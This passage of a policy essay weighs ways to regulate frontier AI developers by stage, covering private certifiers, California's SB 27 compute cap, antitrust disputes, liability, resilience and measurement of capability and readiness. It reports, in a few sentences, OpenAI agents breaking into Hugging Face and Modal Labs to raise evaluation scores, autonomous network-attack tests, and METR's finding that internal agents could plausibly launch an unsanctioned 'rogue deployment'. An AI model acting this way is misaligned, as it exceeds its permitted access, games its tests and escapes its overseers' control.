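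The paper leaves open how strict the rules should be. It argues that the main purpose of regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand dangers that experts still dispute. It also argues that dangerous properties would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect, so a law that applies only after someone has demonstrated such a property would take effect too late.

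A spending trigger is good at finding large companies but may miss dangerous small ones. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that a capability that is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much within a year or so. If Northern spends $1 billion to reach a dangerous capability, a follower might reach it a year later for $100 million and stay below a trigger set at several hundred million. Ball accepts that no regime will control all AI development. He argues for concentrating on the frontier because new dangers appear there first, so governments can see what many others will soon be able to do, though this helps only if they use the intervening year to prepare.

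### Competing private certifiers

In the same paper, Ball proposes that developers choose their own overseer. The government would authorise several private bodies, each with its own technical standards and methods of checking. Developers could opt in to one of these bodies, which would certify that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, they would be protected from tort claims (civil suits for damages) over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

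He wants several certifying bodies so that different approaches can compete on cost, methods of verification and technical quality. This would suit an industry whose companies differ from one another. One certifier might specialise in the internal models of the most advanced developers, and another in companies that publish their weights and can't monitor how people use them. Certifiers could also pass safety information between developers, who risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly.

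Ball wants AI governance to set out a process for dealing with problems as they arise rather than pursue a fixed goal, a distinction he borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argues that methods change too quickly for a central regulator to keep up. He also expects any fixed threshold to spread over time to smaller firms that may not be able to comply, whereas a voluntary scheme imposes nothing on them.

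Competition between certifiers can also lower standards, since a developer will be tempted to choose the most lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities could shop among credit-rating agencies for the best grade. The proposal includes safeguards against this and relies on the government to supervise the certifiers. But officials can't recognise a lax certifier without some of the expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

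The reward for opting in is also poorly matched to some of the gravest risks. Protection from claims over customers' misuse is worth most to a company with many customers and little to one that keeps its best model for its own research. Yet an internal model can cause harm without any customer's involvement, as when OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face. A company that worries more about its own models than about misuse by customers would therefore gain little by opting in.

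### A share of computing power: SB 27

State senator Josh Becker introduced California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day as AB 1. SB 27 uses arithmetic to adjust its requirements to each developer, so it doesn't depend on anyone's plan. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project. Their paper, *Analyzing SB 27*, describes two main mechanisms, both due to begin on 1 April 2027.

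The first caps the share of its computing power that a company may use for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second is a delay, like Amodei's waiting period, that starts from the last change to a frontier model's weights. During the delay, the company may train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but may not use it to automate frontier research. Both apply to a company that has spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past 12 months and trained at least one model above a compute threshold. This trigger is close to the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. Becker expects the bill to cover the five labs moving fastest, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

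The bill does not yet give the percentage or the length of the delay. Suppose the cap is 15 per cent. Northern could use 150,000 of its 1,000,000 chips for frontier research, and Western, a third invented developer with 100,000 chips, could use 15,000. Northern would have ten times as many chips for frontier research as Western, the same ratio as for their total chips.

That preserves their relative positions only if both devoted the same share to research before. Suppose instead that Northern used 60 per cent for research, because it has many customers to serve, and Western used 80 per cent. The table compares the cap with a fixed ceiling of 100,000 research chips for every developer.

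| Chips used for frontier research | Northern | Western | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 600,000 | 80,000 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Cap of 15 per cent | 150,000 | 15,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Ceiling of 100,000 chips | 100,000 | 80,000 | 1.25 to 1 |

The ceiling restricts only Northern, the leader, and nearly closes the gap between the two companies. The percentage cap restricts both and widens the gap, because Western loses 81 per cent of its research capacity and Northern loses 75 per cent. A percentage cap therefore favours companies that already have a large business selling AI. But it may be easier for a leader to accept, and it also slows Western, which matters if Western is the less careful of the two.

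A percentage cap also allows more research chips as the company grows. Northern could return to 600,000 research chips by expanding its total from one million to four million. If it doubled its total every year, that would take two years, so the cap would have delayed its research by roughly that long without stopping the growth. Lifland and colleagues say that SB 27 might delay development by about a year, which they consider a quite optimistic estimate, and they worry that the slowdown will be too small and come too late.

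The $1 billion trigger could also undermine the cap. Suppose Western spends $1.5 billion a year on frontier research. If it cuts the share of its chips used for that research from 80 to 15 per cent and its costs fall in proportion, it will spend about $280 million. After a year under the cap, it would no longer count as a covered developer and could raise the share again, unless the final text prevents this.

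Lifland and colleagues are more worried about an exemption for models below the compute threshold. Algorithms improve so fast that a newly trained small model can probably outperform the older, larger model that the delay would permit, so a company could automate its research with small models and the rule would barely slow it down. A company could also let startups use its newest models to do the research, then benefit from the results. And because the bill lets each developer choose how to measure its computing power, one with many types of chip would have more ways to make the share it uses for research look small.

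Such objections have not put off everyone the bill would slow down. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both California bills based on what he has heard, while another OpenAI employee, who writes as Roon, worries about capping a fraction of compute but likes other parts of SB 27. Mowshowitz endorses the bill, though a year ago he would have feared that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively.

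Under SB 27, the state's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the delay every quarter. From July 2027 it could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety work. Mowshowitz thinks these powers could extend to absolute limits on capability. The legislature would start with a proportional formula, which needs little knowledge of each developer's stage, and let officials move towards common limits as they learn more.

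Congress may intervene first. A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it yet.

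## The case that a shared scheme would fail or be unfair

Common rules and tailored duties both put every frontier developer under one scheme. Some critics think such a scheme would never start, or would soon collapse. Others think it could work but would mainly serve the companies already ahead. A third group argues that governments can reduce the danger with measures that ignore a developer's stage. People often make these arguments together, although the first two partly conflict. Leading companies will more readily accept a scheme that favours them, so an unfair scheme may be easier to set up than a fair one.

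### Whether a scheme could start and survive

Sandra Wachter, professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Huamani and Chan in September that a slowdown was possible "in theory" but would need companies and governments in many countries to cooperate. She called that "highly unrealistic" because of "the current state of the world".

A shared scheme could fail because opposing camps distrust each other and compliance would be hard to verify. China called the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, saw too much distrust between opposing camps for a global agreement, as Das (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought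 that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. One reason to agree is that satellites can't count a company's internal models the way they could count missile silos.

Wachter's objection is strongest against a worldwide slowdown. An American law covering five companies would not need any foreign government's consent, but it would leave Chinese developers free to catch up. American politicians would also have to pass it, and the Estonian commentator Kristjan Port thinks they are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma of their own, according to Daily Baltic's *AI developers face a classic prisoner's dilemma* (2026).

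Secrecy adds another obstacle, because a company deciding whether to accept limits has to guess how advanced its rivals are. Suppose Northern, with a loss of 0.80, and Southern, whose best released model has a loss of 0.90, discuss a voluntary freeze at their present models. If Southern has nothing better, the freeze would keep it a year behind, so it has a reason to refuse. But if it also has an internal model with a loss of 0.78, the freeze would keep it slightly ahead, so it has a reason to accept. Southern's willingness to sign would make Northern suspect that it was hiding a better model. Northern might then withdraw, even if Southern's only reason for signing was that it feared an accident.

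An agreement to halve each company's speed would preserve the gap between them, whatever its size, but Northern could not tell whether Southern had slowed down without knowing how fast Southern was moving.

Port argues that a market leader would risk slowing down only if it could restrain its competitors by holding a more powerful model in reserve, to be released if one of them tried to overtake it. This works only if the leader knows that its reserve model is better than anything its rivals have, and rivals conceal what they have.

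Port adds that parties who can't trust each other or enforce an agreement may turn to an outside authority. A statute binds Northern and Southern whether or not they like the terms, so the argument from secrecy is much weaker against legislation than against a voluntary pact. A pact also has to attract every important company. Hoffman (2026) doubts in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* that AI companies could form anything like the oil exporters' cartel, because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg doesn't want to join one and technology executives are too used to cutthroat competition.

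### Who writes the rules and who can afford them

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, answered Amodei's September essay within a day. He objected that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would agree on standards and on how fast the technology should advance. He did not think "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should set the rules for such an important technology.

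In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez writes that AI needs guardrails and that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. He objects to who writes the rules, and offers two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose bond ratings would count for its capital rules, but never published criteria for other firms to qualify. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three such firms, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European car manufacturers obtained a broad exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers should control who could sell and service them.

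Embedded evaluators can be compared to the rating agencies, but Amodei prefers to compare them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Those supervisors answer to a public authority, not to the banks. Embedded evaluators could end up resembling either group, depending on who appoints them, who pays them and whether they can publish their findings. Elham Tabassi of Brookings told Huamani and Chan that until companies settle and publish their commitments, such auditing will be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

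The proposed antitrust waiver has drawn the most suspicion. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they supply, and a pact to slow AI might count as one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly making such a pact. The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's view that the companies want to keep competitors out, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than this dispute suggests. If he is right, companies may need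 a waiver mainly for limits on pace, which are also the measures that could most help a company that is already ahead.

Gomez's charge fits a private agreement between companies better than the legislation Amodei proposed in November, which Congress would have to pass. Gomez also has a commercial interest, since Cohere would have to follow standards that larger competitors had helped to write. But the suspicion does not depend on his motives. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and this could happen in AI in two ordinary ways.

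First, fixed costs could make a shared scheme unfair to smaller developers. Suppose that the required tests, lawyers and security staff cost any developer $20 million a year. If Northern has $20 billion in revenue and Western has $400 million, Northern spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue on compliance and Western spends 5 per cent. Some costs grow with a company, but designing a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons costs about as much for a developer with few customers as for one with many.

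A leader can also campaign for rules that it already meets. Suppose Northern has spent $100 million on isolating its internal models. A law requiring such isolation would cost Northern nothing more, but Southern would have to spend $100 million. Northern would gain from this law even if the isolation did little for safety. It would also support the law if it sincerely thought isolation essential, so its support doesn't show which motive it has. A company gives better evidence of its motives when it accepts a burden that its rivals escape. Anthropic has done this with its embedded evaluators and its 14-day waiting period, although the waiting period is a small burden.

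The usual reply is that a high threshold exempts small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American companies develop frontier systems, and their sample statute applies to those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company just above that line could afford the $20 million compliance cost, which would be 2 per cent of its research budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a high threshold to reduce pressure towards market concentration and to let regulators focus their scarce staff on the companies that matter most.

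This answers the complaint about fixed costs fairly well, provided the threshold stays high. A training-compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, which was perhaps the most common criticism of SB 1047's trigger. David Sacks has objected to a lower compute threshold. But a higher threshold may miss a larger number of dangerous models, so a legislature has to weigh fairness to small companies against covering those models.

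The threshold also does not help Southern, which is behind but large enough for the law to cover. Northern could keep pressing for requirements that it has already met and Southern has not. Nor does an exemption give a company a say in the rules. If customers or foreign governments adopt the leaders' standard as the mark of a safe product, Cohere may have to meet it anyway.

### Measures that ignore a developer's stage

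Wachter wants governments to hold AI companies more responsible for the risks of their technology. Legal liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes, appeals to anyone worried about secrecy because the developer calculates the risk itself, using information that the regulator lacks.

Suppose an extra month of testing costs $30 million, and the accident it might prevent would cost $2 billion. Northern estimates that testing would cut the chance of an accident from 4 to 1 per cent. That saves $60 million in expected damages, so Northern tests. Southern's weaker model has a 1 per cent chance of causing the accident, which testing would cut to 0.5 per cent. That would save only $10 million, so Southern releases its model without the extra month. The same rule leads each company to take precautions suited to its model without requiring either to reveal its position.

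The calculation fails when the damage is more than the company can pay. If an accident would cost $500 billion and Northern is worth $50 billion, Northern faces at most a tenth of the loss and will take too little care. Liability also comes after the harm, and no court could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed most of them. SB 1047 would have combined liability with prevention by requiring developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care, and letting the attorney general seek damages if a lack of care caused critical harm.

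A company can be liable for a model it uses only internally if the model harms someone outside the company. Hugging Face, for instance, could in principle seek damages from OpenAI. But a victim has to know whose model was responsible, so a developer that conceals an incident may never face a claim. If a model escapes its isolation but causes no damage, there is no victim to bring a claim.

Another approach is to regulate what people do with AI, whoever made it. The same standard could apply to any hospital that uses a model for diagnosis, whether the model came from Northern, Southern or a developer that publishes its weights. The regulator would need to understand hospitals, but not which developer is ahead.

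Such rules can apply much more widely than their supporters intend. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs, insurance and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a small business might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

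Ball and Ramakrishnan add that customers can neither detect nor correct dangerous properties that arise in training. A rule on uses could cover a developer that uses an internal model to trade on financial markets, but it would be hard to apply to a model that does something nobody asked for. 凤凰网's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入"囚徒困境"* (2026) reports that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, to improve their scores in a cybersecurity evaluation. The intended use was a safety test. A legislature could instead list automated AI research as a regulated use, but that would in effect regulate frontier developers.

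Wachter also suggests limiting data centres' access to electricity, water and other resources. A utility can read an electricity meter without learning how a model works, and the limit covers internal models as well as those on sale. But a meter does not show what the chips are doing. If a power limit forced Northern to switch off 300,000 of its million chips, it could take them all from customer services and continue its research at full speed. The lost revenue might eventually slow Northern down, but the public would lose access to its products immediately.

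### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object to making control of developers the centre of AI safety. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs defences that work even when somebody has a dangerous model. They call resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, "the most neglected component today" and want to make it central. Hospitals, for example, could keep systems they can restore after a cyberattack, and laboratories that make DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences.

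Their case also rests on how they expect AI to change society. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which were transformative but still "normal". In the new essay, they and Bommasani argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. They think some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake as its executives, assuming that superintelligence would overcome these limits, and that these critics therefore concentrate on slowing capabilities. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

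A hospital's backups protect it whether the attack comes from Northern's model, Southern's or one that nobody can trace. They also help against an internal model that escapes, so resilience is broader in this respect than rules on use. But resilience offers little protection against a harm that spreads faster than people can respond or from which nobody can recover. The defences also have to be ready in time, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience, as Woollaston (2026) notes in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, but even with funding, thousands of hospitals would still have to replace old software.

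Defenders also need some of the information that developers conceal. If Northern's internal model can find flaws in hospital software that no released model can, hospitals may have only months to repair them, and they will use those months better if they know about this capability. Defenders can build resilience without knowing how developers rank, but early warning about the most capable developer helps them.

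How much warning there will be depends partly on how soon AI can automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take that prospect seriously and plan to measure it. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers produced by frontier AI agents, which suggested to Kapoor and colleagues that agents could not yet do open-ended research. Amodei, by contrast, thinks recursive self-improvement has already begun to speed up progress. If he is right, there may be too little time to build the defences Kapoor and colleagues recommend unless developers are also slowed.

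### Questions of fact that divide the positions

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much unfairness to small companies is worth accepting for a given gain in safety. Much of it, however, depends on questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. How far apart are the developers, and does readiness keep up with capability? Common rules are easier to defend if the companies are close together. If a company can be far behind in monitoring but only slightly behind in capability, duties based on capability alone will miss the danger.
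2. Can any available measurement place a developer accurately? Both a common limit and a common formula need a number that companies cannot easily manipulate. Without one, the case for individual plans, or for measures that ignore a developer's stage, becomes stronger.
3. How much do developers conceal, and how much of that does the law allow, especially about internal models? A regulator that can already demand the important facts has less to fear from secrecy.
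4. Does a developer take more care or less when it learns how far its rivals have got? If disclosure makes companies race harder, publishing their positions could defeat the purpose of a shared scheme, and regulators would have to keep the information confidential.
5. Can an inspector confirm that a company is complying without exposing its trade secrets? If so, one of the main arguments against feasibility loses much of its force.
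6. Would rivals sign an agreement that limits them, and keep to it when breaking it became profitable? If they would not, a shared scheme would depend on governments that can compel them, and Wachter's doubts about cooperation between countries would matter most.

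## How far developers differ in capability and readiness

The leading developers had similar scores on public tests in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, gives Google's new model 53 points, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one point above OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

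The index mostly covers professional work. In one test that Artificial Analysis (2026) has used since a revision in September, models must find and combine evidence from 4,592 pages of documents, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion set by experts. GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2 per cent of these tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 26.2 per cent. A company can lead on such a test without leading in hacking or biology, which safety rules usually cover.

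A company's place in the ranking changes when it releases a model, which may be long after it built the model. Before Gemini 4 Argon, Google had not launched a proprietary model above its smaller Flash class for more than seven months. Its previous large model scores 30 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 41. Judged by those two models in early September, Google would have appeared 12 points behind OpenAI, but it drew level within weeks.

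Leads are also short. Epoch AI, which compiles a separate capability index, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A company can end its own model's lead by releasing a better one, so a company may stay ahead for longer than any one of its models. Even so, a law that listed leaders and followers by name could be out of date within months.

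The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from China and are some months behind the best closed ones. One way to estimate this lag is to find when a closed model first matched the best open model's score on a benchmark, so the estimate depends on the benchmark. If the lag holds, regulators have only those months to act after a closed model first gains a dangerous ability, before an open model has it too and nobody can withdraw it.

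### A sudden advance in hacking

A developer's position on one danger can change faster than its general ranking. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, covers tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had put the network's design through a security review and had not planted any way in. Each model had to find and exploit a route without human help.

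GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of three OpenAI models tested on a network attack, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing power. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier 32-step network attack that the AI Security Institute uses. It did so only in April, in 3 of 10 attempts.

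A law requiring strict isolation for any model able to do this would have covered GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI's duties would have changed from one model to the next.

Part of this jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, under which a modest gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole attack. If an attack needs 32 steps and a model has a 90 per cent chance of completing each one, its chance of completing them all is 0.9^32, or about 3 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it is 72 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because a real attacker can retry a failed step.

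Tests with more levels of difficulty show a smaller change. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tasks that included finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14 per cent for Sol to 63 per cent for Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, "Elite". A regulator who looked only at these results might have seen fast progress but no obvious moment to impose new duties.

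The British result has three limitations: the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9 concludes that the result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. But the missing safeguards matter less when an attacker has the model's weights, because someone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed model's weights can train the safeguards away. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

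All three models came from OpenAI, so the test shows how fast one developer advanced but not how far ahead it was of Anthropic or Google.

### Why capability is getting harder to measure

On 20 November METR published a capability update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR is best known for its time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can do. People first attempt a set of tasks, and METR records how long each one takes them. It then fits a curve to the model's results. If t is the human time for a task and P is the model's chance of success, then

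ln(P / (1 − P)) = β (ln H − ln t)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is H, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With β = 1 and a horizon of 4 hours, for instance, the model has a 50 per cent chance on a 4-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on a 16-hour one. In METR's original plot, the horizon of the best models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

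One difficulty is that METR first has to time people doing the tasks. As models improve, it needs tasks that take people much longer. These are expensive to time, and sometimes nobody finishes one, so METR has to estimate how long it would have taken. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's times would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

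If horizons double every four months, an error by a factor of 2.3 equals almost five months of progress. Such an error would tend to move every model in the same direction, so it might not change the order of developers much. But a law that took effect at a fixed horizon could apply almost five months too early or too late.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same ratio between two developers' horizons may therefore reflect a small or a large difference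 in ability, depending on how long the horizons are.

METR's update also includes tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has produced its largest gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. A developer that concentrates on coding and mathematics will therefore look more advanced on a test of those subjects than on one that requires choosing a good research question.

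Internal company data give another reason for caution. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Because the discrepancy is similar for both companies, it undermines a fixed threshold more than a comparison between them.

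### How much AI speeds up each company's research

Amodei's proposed speed limit concerns one capability, the ability of a company's models to help build better ones. The leading developers have each described this capability but measured different things.

In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it said that some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements can be true. AI may do a growing share of the work while the whole process moves no faster, for example because people still have to approve each large experiment or because further improvements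 are getting harder to find. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a broad impression among staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", though people still set the priorities. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports new figures from November, in which agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

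Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an outside estimate of Anthropic's progress. After spending eleven weeks examining the company's data and holding about fifteen interviews, METR staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

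That range is awkward because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at a factor of two. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

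In the August reports, Anthropic publicly described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. A rule that takes effect at exactly two would treat developers at 1.97 and 2.03 differently, although nobody can measure the acceleration that precisely.

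Google's lower reported acceleration doesn't show that it is behind Anthropic in automating research, because the figures measure different things. Google described its whole research process, OpenAI counted completed tasks, and METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved. A regulator could ask all three companies to report the same measurement, but if a speed limit depended on it, they would have a stronger reason to make it look small.

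### How outsiders grade readiness

The most recent broad comparison of safety practice is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies from published material and a voluntary survey, with a cutoff of 3 June. Seven experts then graded the companies against absolute standards on 37 indicators in six domains. They chose their own weights and kept their individual grades confidential. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

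The table gives the overall result and the three domains most closely related to readiness. "Existential safety" includes companies' plans to keep control of much more capable AI.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
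| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Since the previous edition in December 2025, only Meta's overall grade had risen. Those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen.

The overall grade alone is a poor measure of readiness. It includes matters such as military contracts and whistleblower protection, and 10 of the 37 indicators concern how much information a company shares. A company with excellent security would score badly if it told nobody about it, and a company that shared a lot could score well despite weak security. The reviewers warned that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

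The safety frameworks differ in more specific ways. Anthropic's is comparatively detailed and commits the company to outside audits. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers couldn't establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI that links crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release, so its thresholds don't really bind it. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a full framework.

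Even the stronger companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally, and some had made them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put anything durable in its place. A promise that depends on competitors is also hard to apply when each company hides its progress. One company might carry on because it believes a competitor has a dangerous model too, and the competitor might do the same.

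The results of companies' own safety tests are even harder to compare. In 2025 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation, told California's working group on frontier AI that companies use different technical methods to assess the same risk. It considered a summary such as "low" or "medium" risk of limited use to researchers without enough detail to criticise and repeat the test. An agreed test would not remove every difference. The organisation cited a mathematics benchmark on which Epoch AI's score for an OpenAI model differed substantially from OpenAI's own.

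### Ahead or behind, and prepared or not

Among the leading developers, capability and readiness roughly go together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the best public models and the three highest safety grades. This might suggest that a regulator could rank developers by capability and assume the same ranking for readiness.

A comparative grade cannot show whether a company's safeguards are sufficient for its own models, because that depends on what those models can do. The Index's reviewers ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, for example, based on evidence that ended on 3 June. Weeks later, in July, the Hugging Face break-in involving OpenAI became public.

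The companies further back are not safer by default. DeepSeek and Mistral trail the leaders in capability and failed every domain in the table. xAI competes with the leading companies, yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. The six companies below the top three all earned a D+ or lower overall. Judging by these grades, rules that relaxed duties for every follower would place the lightest requirements on the developers that have prepared the least. That may be acceptable while their models are weak, but if they catch up within months, they will have little time to build the monitoring and security that the leaders have been developing for years.

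A developer's "stage" therefore includes at least two things, capability and readiness, and a rule may need to treat them separately. Capability can determine which safeguards a model needs, and readiness can determine whether the company may proceed or must improve first. Under such a rule, Southern, which is a year behind, would have fewer safeguards to build for now but would not be exempt. It would have to show that those safeguards worked before training a model that needed more.

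Public comparisons don't provide enough information to apply this rule. Capability rankings are based on released models, and the July safety grades are based on what companies chose to publish or put in a survey. No comparable panel has regraded the nine companies since GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon came out. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR needed access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. *Progress Report* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without humans knowing.

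## Whether one number can place every developer

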